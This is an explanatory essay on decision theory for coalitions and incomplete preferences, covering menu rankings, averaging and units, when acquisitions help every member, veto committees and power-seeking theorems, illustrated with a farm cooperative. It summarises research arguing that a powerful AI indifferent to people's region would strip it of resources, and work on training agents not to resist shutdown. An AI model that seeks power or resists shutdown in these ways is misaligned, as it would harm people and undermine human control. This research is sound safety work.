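Foster takes the collection of preferences as given, but Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed that an observer can sometimes infer such a collection from how a person ranks menus. The person chooses a menu now and an item from it later. If the person values flexibility, a menu is at least as good to them as any part of it, and two menus combined may be strictly better than either alone. For example, a diner who expects to want steak may still prefer a restaurant that also serves fish.

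Kreps's theorem applies when the person can rank all menus consistently and never prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it. It also requires that if adding B to A brings no benefit, adding B still brings none after A has been enlarged with other options. The person then ranks menus by a score of the form

U(A) = Σₛ max over x in A of u(x, s),

where each s is a possible future taste and u(x, s) is the utility of option x under that taste. The person behaves as if uncertain about their own future tastes. Each maximum is an attainable utility for one taste, so the score is a weighted sum of attainable utilities, with the weights already multiplied into u.

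Kreps's formula also lets us recover the Pareto comparison from an average. Adding B to A can't lower any of the maxima, so the average stays the same only if every maximum does. That happens exactly when A is at least as good as B for every taste. In Kamala's case, the average for {w, z} stays at 4 when she adds x and y, so {w, z} is at least as good as {x, y} in both moods. The average for w alone rises from 0 to 2.5 when she adds y, so w is not at least as good as y in both moods. Comparing the separate averages of w and y wouldn't show this, since both are 0.

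In *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, Nehring (1999) studies choices in which the menu a person ends up with depends on uncertain events. He shows that people maximise the expected value of indirect utility if their preferences satisfy the usual axioms for choice under uncertainty and an axiom expressing a preference for "more opportunities in expectation". His method also yields a simple proof of Kreps's theorem.

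The tastes in Kreps's formula are not unique, because different collections can produce the same ranking of menus. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, obtain uniqueness results by letting people choose among menus that contain lotteries as well as sure options. Even then, we can't separate the probability of a taste from the units of its utility using the ranking of menus alone. If we multiply u by three for one taste and divide that taste's probability by three, their product doesn't change, so neither does any ranking.

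### Representing an incomplete order

An average with positive weights contains less information than the vector. If one vector ranks above another, its average is higher, but a vector with a higher average doesn't necessarily rank above the other. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory of utility with this one-way relation between preferences and numbers. Aumann drops the assumption that people can compare any two options, which he considered perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, even as a standard of rationality.

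Aumann gives the example of someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea. With the chances reversed, the same person prefers the gamble. They may still be unwilling to name the exact chances at which their preference would switch. In Aumann's theory, such a person still has a utility function that gives higher numbers to preferred options. But many different functions do this, and they differ in how they rank the options that the person has not compared.

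Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, show that a set of utility functions can represent an incomplete preference order over lotteries. Given consistency and continuity conditions, one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. They mention coalitions as a reason to study such preferences because, they argue, it is natural in models of bargaining between coalitions to describe what a coalition wants by a vector of utility functions, one for each member, which makes the coalition's preferences incomplete.

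Their theorem ranks lotteries that all the members would share. The attainable-utility vector ranks situations by what the coalition could do for each member, with a plan chosen separately for each one. The rule for comparing the entries is the same, but a coalition that could not rank two plans might still be able to rank two sets of plans, just as Kamala could rank menus although her moods disagreed about every film.

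A coalition can also use a range of weights, which is a compromise between a single average and the full vector. Like the person with the cocoa, the farm's members might agree that the birds deserve between 20 and 40 per cent of the weight without agreeing on a figure. If grain and cattle share the rest equally, the gap between the averages of any two choices changes linearly with the birds' weight, so the members need only check the ends of the range. Full drainage raises the average by 5.6 when the birds get 20 per cent and by 2.2 when they get 40, compared with 4.8 and 2.1 for partial drainage and 1.2 and 0.9 for the truck, so it has the highest average throughout the range. If the range ran from 20 to 60 per cent, the members would have no agreed answer, because both drainage schemes lower the average at the upper end.

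### The average needs a common scale

Weights are meaningful only if the members' utilities are in comparable units. The members' utility functions don't supply such units, because multiplying all of one member's utilities by the same positive number leaves that member's goal unchanged.

Suppose the bird member's figures are three times as large, and nothing else about the farm is different.

| Choice | Grain | Cattle | Birds, multiplied by three | Original average | New average |
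|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline everything | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 16.67 |
| Buy a truck | 12 | 11 | 30 | 11 | 17.67 |
| Drain part of the marsh | 19 | 16 | 12 | 13 | 15.67 |
| Drain all of the marsh | 20 | 18 | 6 | 13.33 | 14.67 |

Multiplying one member's entries by three makes both drainage schemes lower the average instead of raising it, and full drainage falls from first place to last. The Pareto comparisons stay the same, because the multiplication doesn't change which of two entries is higher for that member.

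The new equal-weight average ranks the choices exactly as the old figures would with weights of 1/5 on grain, 1/5 on cattle and 3/5 on the birds. Changing the units therefore has the same effect as changing the weights. Members who agree to "count everyone equally" still haven't settled what to do about the marsh, because equal weights lead to opposite decisions in the two tables.

The equivalence theorem still holds when the units change because it covers all possible weights. Changing the units only alters which weights correspond to which ranking, so if no weights make the average fall in the old units, none do in the new ones. Comparing arithmetic averages under a single set of weights requires common units but not a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to one member's utilities shifts every average by the same amount. If every figure for the birds were 100 higher, for example,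 all four averages would rise by 33.33.

Foster observes that Arrow's measure is easy to calculate once people have agreed on the utilities and the probabilities. For one person with uncertain tastes, evidence can at least help with the probabilities. Kamala could record how often each mood occurs. In a coalition with fixed goals, every goal is always present, so a weight of 1/3 on the birds is a decision about how much the bird member's utility should count, not an estimate of how often the coalition will want birds.

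This difficulty is easy to overlook in the orbit theorems, because the goals in an orbit are rearrangements of one another and so share a scale. The farm's goals have no built-in common scale, so the cooperative's members must agree on how many wagonloads of grain are worth a given improvement for the birds before they can average the goals' entries.

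## When does an acquisition raise what every member can attain?

If an acquisition doesn't reduce what any member can attain, the coalition can approve it without agreeing on weights or units, because it doesn't lower any weighted average of these amounts. Whether an acquisition passes this test depends on the plans it adds, the plans it rules out, and what the members compare it with.

### Acquiring compared with declining

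A member's attainable utility today already counts every purchase the coalition could make today. The *Bellman equation*, a basic result in reinforcement learning, makes this explicit. In words, the best that a member can do from the present situation is found by trying each possible first step, adding today's reward to the discounted value of the best continuation, and taking the highest total. In symbols, where s′ is the situation that follows action a,

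Vᵢ(s) = max over actions a of (Rᵢ(s) + γ × E[Vᵢ(s′)]).

If the only possible first steps are to acquire and to decline, Vᵢ(s) is the larger of what member i could attain after acquiring and what member i could attain after declining. What member i could attain after acquiring therefore can't exceed Vᵢ(s), so an acquisition can never look like a gain when measured against Vᵢ(s).

On the farm, while the truck and both drainage schemes are on offer, the attainable-utility vector is (20, 18, 10), the highest figure for each member across the four choices. Compared with that, buying the truck, which yields (12, 11, 10), looks like a loss of 8 for grain and 7 for cattle. If only the truck is on offer, the vector rises to (12, 11, 10) as soon as the seller offers it, and buying the truck doesn't change the vector. The useful comparison is between (12, 11, 10) after buying and (10, 10, 10) after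 declining.

Turner and colleagues treat power-seeking as relative in the same way. They compare actions by the average POWER of the states each one leads to, rather than comparing those states with the present one. The blog post *Towards a New Impact Measure* distinguishes actions that, compared with doing nothing, reduce the outcomes an agent can reach from actions that expand them. Most purchases do some of both, since the money can't be spent again.

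Declining an offer here means that it lapses for good. If the seller would offer the same truck tomorrow at the same price, a coalition that declined today would lose only a day's use of it, and the comparison would measure the effect of the delay instead of the value of the truck.

### Keeping every old plan

Suppose that every plan available after declining is still available after acquiring, with the same results. Then no member's entry is lower after acquiring.

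To prove this, we can take any member and the plan that would serve that member best if the coalition declined the acquisition. The coalition could still follow this plan after acquiring, and it would give the member the same expected utility, so the member's best plan after acquiring must be at least as good. The argument works for each member separately, so it doesn't matter how much their goals conflict.

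An acquisition raises a member's entry exactly when it makes possible a plan that is better for that member than every old one. The truck makes new plans possible for grain and cattle, but none is better for the birds than their best old plan, so the birds' entry stays at 10.

Free information satisfies the condition. As Tarsney explains, an agent can always ignore information and act as it would have without it, so free information can only add to the lotteries over outcomes that the agent can choose from. For example, if the cooperative gets a free and perfectly reliable forecast before sowing, it can sow wheat in dry years for 14 wagonloads and barley in wet ones for 9. The grower's entry then rises from 10 to 11.5. The other two members lose nothing, because the cooperative can still follow the plans that suited them without using the forecast.

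The condition requires, among other things, that the acquisition use up nothing of value. If the money for the truck would otherwise have paid a warden to guard the nests, buying the truck rules out the best old plan for the birds, and their entry might fall from 10 to 9.

The coalition must also be able to leave the gain unused and have everything else, including other people's reactions, go on as before. A gift of pasture fails this test if it comes with a legal duty to keep the land drained. A chest of gold that attracts thieves also fails, because the cooperative can leave the gold untouched and still be robbed.

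The last condition is that no member minds the acquisition itself. Members can care about how they got their resources. If the bird member also wanted a farm without engines, leaving the truck in the barn forever would not restore the old outcome. Tarsney accepts that if agents can be averse to seeking power, nobody can be certain that an agent will take any particular route to it. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should think an aversion to power as likely as an attraction to it, so agents might still tend to seek power on balance. But a coalition that has an averse member knows about the aversion, so an attraction that some other agent might have had doesn't offset it.

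### Getting back to the old plans

A coalition that gives up some old plans may be able to recover them later. Turner's dissertation proves a related result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, so delay doesn't matter to them. If an agent in one state can reach another state with probability 1, its best attainable average reward from the first state is at least as high as from the second, whatever its goal. So if the farm could sell the truck at any time for what it cost and return to exactly where it would have been, buying it could not lower any member's long-run entry.

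The result can fail if the chance of getting back is less than 1. Suppose the farm has drained part of the marsh, which cuts the birds' entry from 10 to 4, and a single attempt at restoration has an even chance of success. The birds' entry is then 7, halfway between 4 and 10, which is still lower than if the farm had declined. If the farm could keep trying, with an even chance each time, its probability of success would rise from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8 and so on towards 1. The long-run entry would then return to 10, but a member who cares about the years before the marsh is restored would still lose.

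### Is the result trivial?

Gallow, one of the sceptics Tarsney replies to, objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. If "power" means the "cost-free" ability to pursue one's ends, then more power does no harm by definition. Tarsney accepts that his own results are elementary but points out that they also bear on what agents would give up or risk for more power.

Suppose that buying the farm's truck brings a probability p of a disaster that leaves every member with 0. The grower still gains if 12(1 − p) is more than 10, so p must be below 1/6. The cattle keeper gains if p is below 1/11. The bird member has nothing to gain from the truck, so any risk lowers that member's entry. If the truck also raised this entry to 10.5, the bird member would gain if p were below 1/21. This is the lowest of the three limits, so every member would gain if p were below it.

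Tarsney's stronger condition guarantees some such margin. It requires the old set of lotteries to lie in the *interior* of the new one, so that from any old lottery the agent can shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. The agent can then do strictly better on any goal that isn't indifferent among all outcomes, by shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Money or energy might come close to doing this, though Tarsney notes that the claim involves a good deal of idealisation.

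He also concedes that real options will rarely if ever satisfy either condition, since most choices rule something out. But he argues that idealised results can still be informative. For example, the theorem that free information does no harm is useful even though information is almost never free.

### A model of gathering resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a model in which extra resources never make a plan unavailable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), described their subject as strategies that tend to be useful for most possible ends.

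Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and the actions available there depend on the resources it allocates from a common pool. Actions may consume resources or produce new ones, and anything the agent doesn't allocate stays in the pool. When the agent stops, its utility is the sum of the scores it gives each region's final state.

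An agent with a larger pool of resources can ignore the extra and do whatever it could have done with the smaller pool. This is the inclusion condition, and it is why Benson-Tilsen and Soares can say that resources "are never detrimental" in their model. Any disadvantage of an acquisition must therefore come from what it uses up or from its effect on the region the resources come from.

In the paper, a *cheap lunch* is a course of action in one region that preserves the resources it draws on and at some point produces new ones. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. The paper's example of a cheap lunch is making solar panels, which uses energy that the panels later recover. The formal definition is stricter, because it requires each action to preserve its resources, so the panels qualify only if building them and recovering the energy count as a single action.

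Their central theorem concerns a region whose state makes no difference to the agent's utility. If a cheap lunch there yields enough for the agent to do better elsewhere than it could without the region's resources, then every best strategy gathers resources from the region. The proof combines the cheap lunch with the better strategy elsewhere. This combination beats any strategy that takes no resources from the region, because the agent gains elsewhere and loses nothing in the region itself.

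The theorem also covers an agent that cares about the region, provided the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility. Suppose the farm's marsh accounts for all 10 units of the birds' entry, and draining it fully would pay for nest boxes elsewhere worth 2 units. The theorem then does not guarantee that the best strategy for the birds takes resources from the marsh, because the guarantee requires that the proceeds could buy more than 10 units.

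A coalition can apply these results one member at a time. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, including each member's best one. A free lunch in a region that no member cares about therefore can't lower any member's entry, and it raises the entry of every member who can use the proceeds. But a cheap lunch may fit around the best plan for grain and clash with the best plan for cattle, because the lunch and the cattle plan need the same tractor in the same week.

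Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a small "Bit Universe". Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means permanently disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. If it is indifferent to a region, and the other regions start with at least as many 0s as that region has bits, every best strategy burns all of the region's bits or all but one.

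Suppose that a coalition has two members and a universe of two regions. One member wants 1s in the first region, which starts as 0000, and the other wants 1s in the second, which starts as 1111. If they leave the second region alone, the best they can do for the first member is to burn two of the four 0s and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s. If they burn the second region, they can turn all four 0s into 1s. The vector goes from (2, 4) to (4, 0). The second region's resources are as useful as the theorem implies, but the second member wanted them left in place.

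Outsiders also have no entry in the vector, so the members' agreement does not show how an acquisition affects them. Concern about outsiders motivated the model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI agent with no preferences about the region where people live would strip it of resources whenever doing so brought a net gain. Having more energy available elsewhere would not protect the region, because the agent could take the resources in both places. Someone who expects the agent to leave people alone must argue that stripping the region would use more resources than it yields.

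The theorems assume an agent that can find the best strategy, stands outside the universe it acts on, and has a utility that adds up over independent regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real agents have limited abilities and are part of their environment, and that physics has no built-in boundaries between regions. Thorstad criticises their paper along with other work on power-seeking theorems. Tarsney objects that results with such specific assumptions about the environment give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. Tarsney's objection matters less to a coalition that can check whether its situation fits the model.

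### Paying for an acquisition

Most acquisitions have a price, so the coalition can't keep every old plan. In the simplest case, the gain and the cost are in a single currency that every member values. Let Vᵢ(m) be what member i could attain if the common fund held m, and suppose Vᵢ rises with m for every member. A purchase that costs k and brings in g changes member i's entry from Vᵢ(m) to Vᵢ(m − k + g). Every entry rises if g is more than k and falls if g is less than k.

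The members don't need to value money equally for this to work. An extra 100 might add 3 to one entry and 0.01 to another, but it raises both. But every member must have some use for the money, and the proceeds must arrive before the best plan for any member requires the money that was spent.

Things are harder when the coalition gives up one resource to get another. Suppose that the farm can give up c units of water for d units of land. For member i, each extra unit of land adds aᵢ to attainable utility and each unit of water given up subtracts bᵢ, with both numbers positive. The entry changes by aᵢd − bᵢc, so member i gains exactly when

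c/d < aᵢ/bᵢ.

The left side is the amount of water the coalition gives up per unit of land. The right side is the most water it could give up per unit of land without lowering member i's entry. Every member gains only if the left side is below the smallest of these right-side values across members.

Suppose the ratio is 3 for grain, 2 for cattle and 0.5 for the birds, which need water far more than land. If a unit of water is worth 1 to each member, buying one unit of land changes the entries as follows.

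| Price of one unit of land, in water | Grain | Cattle | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | +2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −3.5 |

All three members gain only when the price is below 0.5. At a price of 1, the average change is still positive, but the bird member loses. The condition doesn't require a common unit of utility, because tripling the birds' figures would triple both aᵢ and bᵢ and leave their ratio at 0.5.

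At a price above 3, everyone would gain from the opposite trade, selling land for water. Between 0.5 and 3, no trade in either direction benefits all three. A new member can widen this range but never narrow it, because the range runs from the members' smallest ratio to their largest. If the coalition had a member for every possible ratio, the range would cover every positive price, and no exchange of land for water would benefit everyone.

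The ratios are fixed only for small trades. As the farm gives up more water, each remaining unit usually becomes more valuable, and each extra unit of land less valuable. With such diminishing returns, calculating from the initial ratios overstates each member's gain. The members still can't all gain if the price is above the smallest ratio, but a price below it no longer guarantees that they all gain from a large purchase.

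### Every member and every possible goal

The inclusion condition protects any goal that depends only on the outcomes, whether or not a member holds it. If we want exactly that much protection, we can relax the condition slightly. Suppose that there are finitely many outcomes, and write each lottery as a list of their probabilities, so that expected utility is linear in them. The *convex hull* of a set of lotteries contains all the lotteries in the set and all their probabilistic mixtures. Provided that a best lottery always exists, as it does when the coalition has finitely many plans,

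no possible goal loses from an acquisition if and only if the convex hull of the lotteries attainable after acquiring contains the convex hull of those attainable after declining.

The proof uses the *support function* of a set, which gives the highest expected utility in the set for each goal. Mixing lotteries never raises this maximum, because the expected utility of a mixture is an average of the expected utilities of the lotteries in it. A set and its convex hull therefore have the same support function. If the new hull contains the old one, the new maximum is at least as high for every goal.

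For the other direction, suppose that some old lottery lies outside the new hull. A flat boundary, or *hyperplane*, then separates that lottery from the whole new hull. The direction perpendicular to this boundary gives a number for each outcome. Using these numbers as utilities defines a goal for which the old lottery is better than everything in the new set, so a member with that goal can attain less than before. Tarsney uses the same separation argument to show that a strictly larger set of lotteries strictly benefits some goals.

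For example, suppose the county will choose one of four routes for a new road by drawing one of four tickets, one for each route. The cooperative can buy the right to remove any one ticket, or it can buy two extra tickets for any one route. Neither purchase includes the original draw among its options. But if the cooperative chose at random which ticket to remove, or which route gets the extra tickets, every route would again have a 1/4 chance. Both hulls therefore contain the original draw, so neither purchase can lower what any member could attain, and both raise it for every member who isn't indifferent among the routes.

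| Member's goal | Decline | Remove one ticket | Add two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular route is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| One particular route is worth 0, the others 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 5/6 |

Someone who wants a particular route prefers the extra tickets, and someone who wants to avoid a particular route prefers the removal. Neither hull contains the other, because removing a ticket never gives any route more than a 1/3 chance and adding two never gives any route less than a 1/6 chance. Tarsney's proof that some pairs of options can't be ranked by power uses a general version of this example.

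A coalition with fixed goals needs a much weaker condition than containment, because it has to check the support function only at its own members' goals. An acquisition can even replace every old option and still benefit all the members, just as replacing {x, y} with {w, z} would benefit Kamala in both moods. Suppose Ann and Ben can choose between a and b if they decline and between c and d if they acquire. Cleo isn't a member yet, and her utility for each option is halfway between theirs.

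| | a | b | c | d | Best after declining | Best after acquiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Cleo | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Ann gains from c and Ben from d. The number of options stays the same, so counting them would not show the improvement. Turner and colleagues' orbit comparison would also give a tie, because swapping a with c and b with d turns the old pair of options into the new pair and vice versa.

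The acquisition fails the convex-hull test, however, because neither a nor b is a mixture of c and d. Cleo is one of those who lose, even though her goal is an equal mixture of two goals whose holders gain. Her best old option is worth 1 more to her than her best new one, so anyone whose utilities for the four options all differ from hers by less than 0.5 would lose too.

If Ann and Ben will always be the only members, they can ignore such goals. If they expect Cleo to join, or aren't sure their own goals will stay the same, they should test the acquisition against every goal the coalition might later have.

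## When does an acquisition raise the average but leave some member worse off?

Ann and Ben could ignore Cleo's loss because she was not yet a member. Even when an existing member loses, the average rises if the other members' weighted gains exceed the loss. This can happen in several ways, which call for different remedies.

### Four mechanisms

The simplest case is a price above one member's exchange ratio but low enough to raise the average. In the earlier trade of water for land, the members' ratios sum to 5.5, so at a price of p the three entries change by 5.5 − 3p in total. The equal-weight average therefore rises at any price below about 1.83, but the bird member loses at any price above 0.5. A seller who charged 0.5 or less would avoid that loss.

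A cheaper seller would not help if the acquisition destroys something a member values for its own sake. Full drainage would cut the birds' entry from 10 to 2 even if the contractor worked for free, because the birds would lose the marsh. To restore the entry, the cooperative would need to replace what the marsh provided for the birds, for example with a new wetland next door.

An irreversible choice can also open many options while closing the few that one member needs. Suppose the farm has ten crop rotations to choose from, and a marketing scheme would permanently replace them with forty others. The new rotations suit grain and cattle better, but none leaves the winter stubble that the birds feed on. The vector goes from (10, 10, 10) to (13, 12, 7), and the average rises to 10.67. The scheme looks excellent by a count of options, and if the reward from each rotation were an independent uniform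 draw, POWER would rise from 10/11 to 40/41. The harm to the birds depends on the scheme being permanent, because if the farm could leave after a year at no cost, they would lose only a year of stubble.

In each of these cases only one member loses, but most members can lose when the gain goes to a single member. For example, the cooperative might flood some fields to make a large wetland and move from (10, 10, 10) to (9, 9, 25). The average rises to 14.33, but two of the three members are worse off and the median falls to 9. The bird member gains 15 units, so it could plausibly make a side payment worth 1 unit each to the grower and the cattle keeper, which would cancel their losses.

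### The weight at which the result flips

Suppose one member loses an amount l, the others gain g on average, and the loser has weight b while the others share the rest equally. The weighted average then changes by

(1 − b)g − bl,

which is positive exactly when b is less than g/(g + l). For full drainage, where g is 9 and l is 8, this is the 9 − 17b found earlier, so the average rises only while the bird member's weight is below 9/17, or about 0.53.

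| Acquisition | Change in grain, cattle, birds | Change in equal-weight average | The average rises if the birds' weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land at a price of 1 | +2, +1, −0.5 | +0.83 | below 3/4 |
| Full drainage | +10, +8, −8 | +3.33 | below 9/17 |
| Marketing scheme | +3, +2, −3 | +0.67 | below 5/11 |
| Large wetland | −1, −1, +15 | +4.33 | above 1/16 |

Acquiring the wetland raises the average only if the bird member's weight is above a minimum, rather than below a maximum, because that member is the one who gains. Even a member with a tenth of the total weight could gain enough to raise the average while the other two lose.

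The threshold for full drainage depends little on how the grower and the cattle keeper divide the remaining weight. It is 0.50 if the cattle keeper gets all of it and about 0.56 if the grower does. The units matter much more. Tripling the bird member's figures would raise l to 24 and lower the threshold to 3/11, or about 0.27. That is less than an equal share, which is why tripling those figures earlier turned full drainage from the best choice into the worst.

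### Losses to improbable goals

Averaging over a wide distribution of goals can hide a severe loss on one goal, because each goal has little weight. Suppose 1,000 goals are equally likely, and an acquisition raises what the coalition could attain by 0.01 for each of 999 goals but lowers it by 9 for the remaining goal. The gains add 0.00999 to the average and the loss subtracts 0.009, so the average rises even though the loss is 900 times as large as any single gain.

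If a coalition of three contains the losing goal, its vector changes by (+0.01, +0.01, −9), and even the equal-weight average of its three entries falls by almost 3. The loss was hard to see in the wider average because 997 of the goals belonged to nobody in the coalition.

With a continuous distribution, such as rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, any single goal has probability zero. Goals very similar to the losing one will usually lose too, but together they may still be so improbable that the average barely moves. If the average is estimated from a sample, the sample may also omit the losing goal. A random sample of 30 goals, the default number in Turner and colleagues' robot experiments, would include the losing goal among the 1,000 only 3 per cent of the time.

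A coalition that looks at its own members' entries avoids these problems, but it still has to decide what to do when an acquisition raises some entries and lowers others.

### A committee with vetoes

One option is to give every member a veto, so that a change goes ahead only if it lowers nobody's entry. In 2019, the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that committees of this kind are a good model of markets, which nobody can easily exploit but which don't seem to maximise any single utility function. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell describe that argument and explain why he no longer accepts it.

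The farm's committee would buy the truck and refuse both drainage schemes. But if the farm had started with the marsh fully drained, at (20, 18, 2), the committee would refuse to restore it, because the grower would lose 10 and the cattle keeper 8. When two situations are unranked, the committee keeps the one it already has.

This isn't necessarily a mistake. A trader can exploit someone with circular preferences by charging a small fee for each swap until they have what they started with, minus the fees. That can't happen to the committee if it accepts only changes that raise at least one entry and lower none, because the sum of the entries then rises with every change and the committee never returns to an earlier position.

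Wentworth also argued that a committee can represent any consistent but incomplete preferences over finitely many options. The smallest number of members needed is the *order dimension* of the preferences. For the farm's original four choices, it is two, because the grower and the bird member would leave the same pairs unranked without the cattle keeper.

Refusing every mixed change can be expensive, however. Suppose the farm could make three changes, each of which hurts a different member.

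| Change | Grain | Cattle | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain part of the marsh | +9 | +6 | −6 |
| Turn grain fields into wet meadow | −6 | +9 | +6 |
| Turn pasture into fallow | +6 | −6 | +9 |
| All three, if the effects add | +9 | +9 | +9 |

The committee would veto each change by itself, yet all three together would take the farm from (10, 10, 10) to (19, 19, 19) if their effects add. The meadow might attract fewer birds once the marsh beside it is dry, though, so the members would have to work out the vector for the whole package. If the package raises every entry, and the three changes are on offer at the same time, the members can vote on them together.

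It is harder if the offers arrive one at a time, in the order of the table, and lapse when the committee refuses them. After the drainage and the meadow, the farm would be at (13, 25, 10). The fallow would then take it to (19, 19, 19), but the cattle keeper would veto the fallow because it would lower the cattle entry from 25 to 19. A grower who foresees this will veto the meadow, because the grain entry would fall from 19 to 13 and not recover. A bird member who foresees that veto will refuse the drainage, so everyone stays at 10 when everyone could have had 19.

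### Agreeing in advance

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members of such a committee would do better to give up some of their vetoes before any offers arrive. In their example, the two of them have to share a pizza and get random offers to swap it for another. Their utilities for three of the toppings are as follows.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
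| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which each gives up the veto that blocks the other.

Whether both gain depends on how often each swap is available. Suppose on 60 evenings they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni, and on 20 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy. If both give up their vetoes, David loses 1 on each of the 60 evenings and gains 2 on each of the 20, so he is worse off overall.

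Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem by adding chance to the contract. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability chosen to keep the expected number of anchovy evenings the same. Here, that probability is 1/3. In expectation, this replaces 20 mushroom evenings with 20 pepperoni evenings, a change both of them want.

| Arrangement | David's total | John's total |
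|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 200 | 100 |
| Both give them up | 180 | 200 |
| Only John gives his up | 240 | 80 |
| David gives his up with probability 1/3 | 220 expected | 120 expected |

The same method works whenever B ranks above A and a third option, C, is unranked against both. The members can agree to choose at random between treating C as better than A and treating B as better than C, with the probabilities set so that C comes up as often as before and B replaces A some of the time. The farm has such a trio, with declining as A, the truck as B and full drainage as C. If no such trio exists, unranked options behave like ties and a single utility function can represent the preferences.

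Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members who can make contracts will keep filling in the gaps in the Pareto order until the group acts like a single utility maximiser. An average with positive weights is one way to fill them, so their argument gives a coalition some reason to agree on weights, even though its members want different things.

The argument is presented as an intuitive sketch with several acknowledged weaknesses. The members are short-sighted when they consider a swap but far-sighted when they sign the contract. They also have to agree on how likely each offer is, and bargaining over the terms must not break down. If the value of holding a particular pizza changes as time runs out, the members may need to commit to a policy for responding to offers instead of a fixed ranking.

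### Is a gamble better if none of its outcomes is?

The random contract raises both expected totals but always leaves one person worse off. If the draw takes away David's veto, he gets 180 instead of 200. Otherwise, John gets 80 instead of 100. Neither outcome ranks above keeping the vetoes, so it may seem odd to prefer the gamble.

Philosophers have debated this for individuals who can't rank all their options. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) argue that decision theory should give such people useful advice instead of treating them as irrational, since incomplete preferences are common in ordinary life. They are among those who defend a principle close to *Statewise Maximality*. Under this principle, it is reasonable not to prefer a gamble if its outcome is certain not to be preferable to the alternative's. John and David could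 therefore reasonably decline to sign.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) reject the principle in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. They describe a job that pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a gamble with an even chance of a job at $100,000 with 55 days or one at $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might be unable to rank the first job against either of the others and still prefer it to the gamble, which on average offers $10,000 less and five fewer days. They argue that considerations such as money and free time can count for or against a gamble even when they don't settle how its individual outcomes compare.

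The same reasoning supports the contract if we replace money and holidays with members. The analogy is closest when the members are parts of one agent, because the employee who draws the low salary at least gets the long holidays. When David has an unlucky draw, the benefit goes to John instead. A coalition of separate people may therefore want to limit how much any member can lose, as well as checking that everyone gains on average.

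### Looking ahead without a full ranking

Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that far-sighted members can avoid these losses without agreeing on a full ranking. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or risk following a plan that is worse by their own preferences. The question matters to him because he hopes to train AI agents that have no preference between courses of action of different lengths, so that they have no reason to resist being switched off. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) develop a training method for this purpose in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*.

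Thornley proposes the *Caprice Rule* for sequences of choices. An agent should not follow a sequence if another available sequence is at least as good on every one of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. The agent can choose freely among the remaining sequences.

Suppose the farm's members know that the drainage, the meadow and the fallow will all be offered. The rule forbids refusing all three or accepting only one, because accepting all three gives (19, 19, 19), which is better. It allows accepting all three or any two. For example, the drainage and the meadow alone give (13, 25, 10). The rule doesn't rank this above or below (19, 19, 19), because the cattle entry is higher but the other two are lower. No permitted sequence leaves any member below the original 10.

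However, the rule doesn't give anyone a veto. If the only offer the farm will ever get is to drain part of the marsh, draining and declining are unranked, so the rule permits both. The veto committee would protect the bird member here, but it would also miss out on packages that help everyone.

Wentworth objects that agents often don't know which offers they will get. Thornley replies that they can treat an uncertain offer as a gamble. Suppose the meadow and the fallow will both follow the drainage with probability p, and that otherwise neither will. Accepting the drainage then gives the birds an expected entry of 4 + 15p, which is more than 10 if p is above 0.4. The other two members gain at any value of p, so accepting ranks higher than declining if p is above 0.4, and the two options are unranked if p is below 0.4.

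### Choices that depend on the past

Another objection concerns an agent's reasons at a later choice. Suppose the cooperative can stay at (10, 10, 10), or give that up for a later choice between (20, 18, 2) and (9, 9, 9). If it gives up the first option and then takes (9, 9, 9), it has made every member worse off. Thornley's policy rules this out by forbidding an agent to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

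The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects in a reply to Thornley that the earlier option, once gone, gives the agent no reason to avoid (9, 9, 9). He points out that no remaining option is better than the one the policy excludes. In this example, (20, 18, 2) is only unranked against (9, 9, 9). Gustafsson assumes that a rational choice depends on what can still happen, not on how the agent got there. Thornley's policy requires the past to matter, at least when the agent has no preference between the remaining options.

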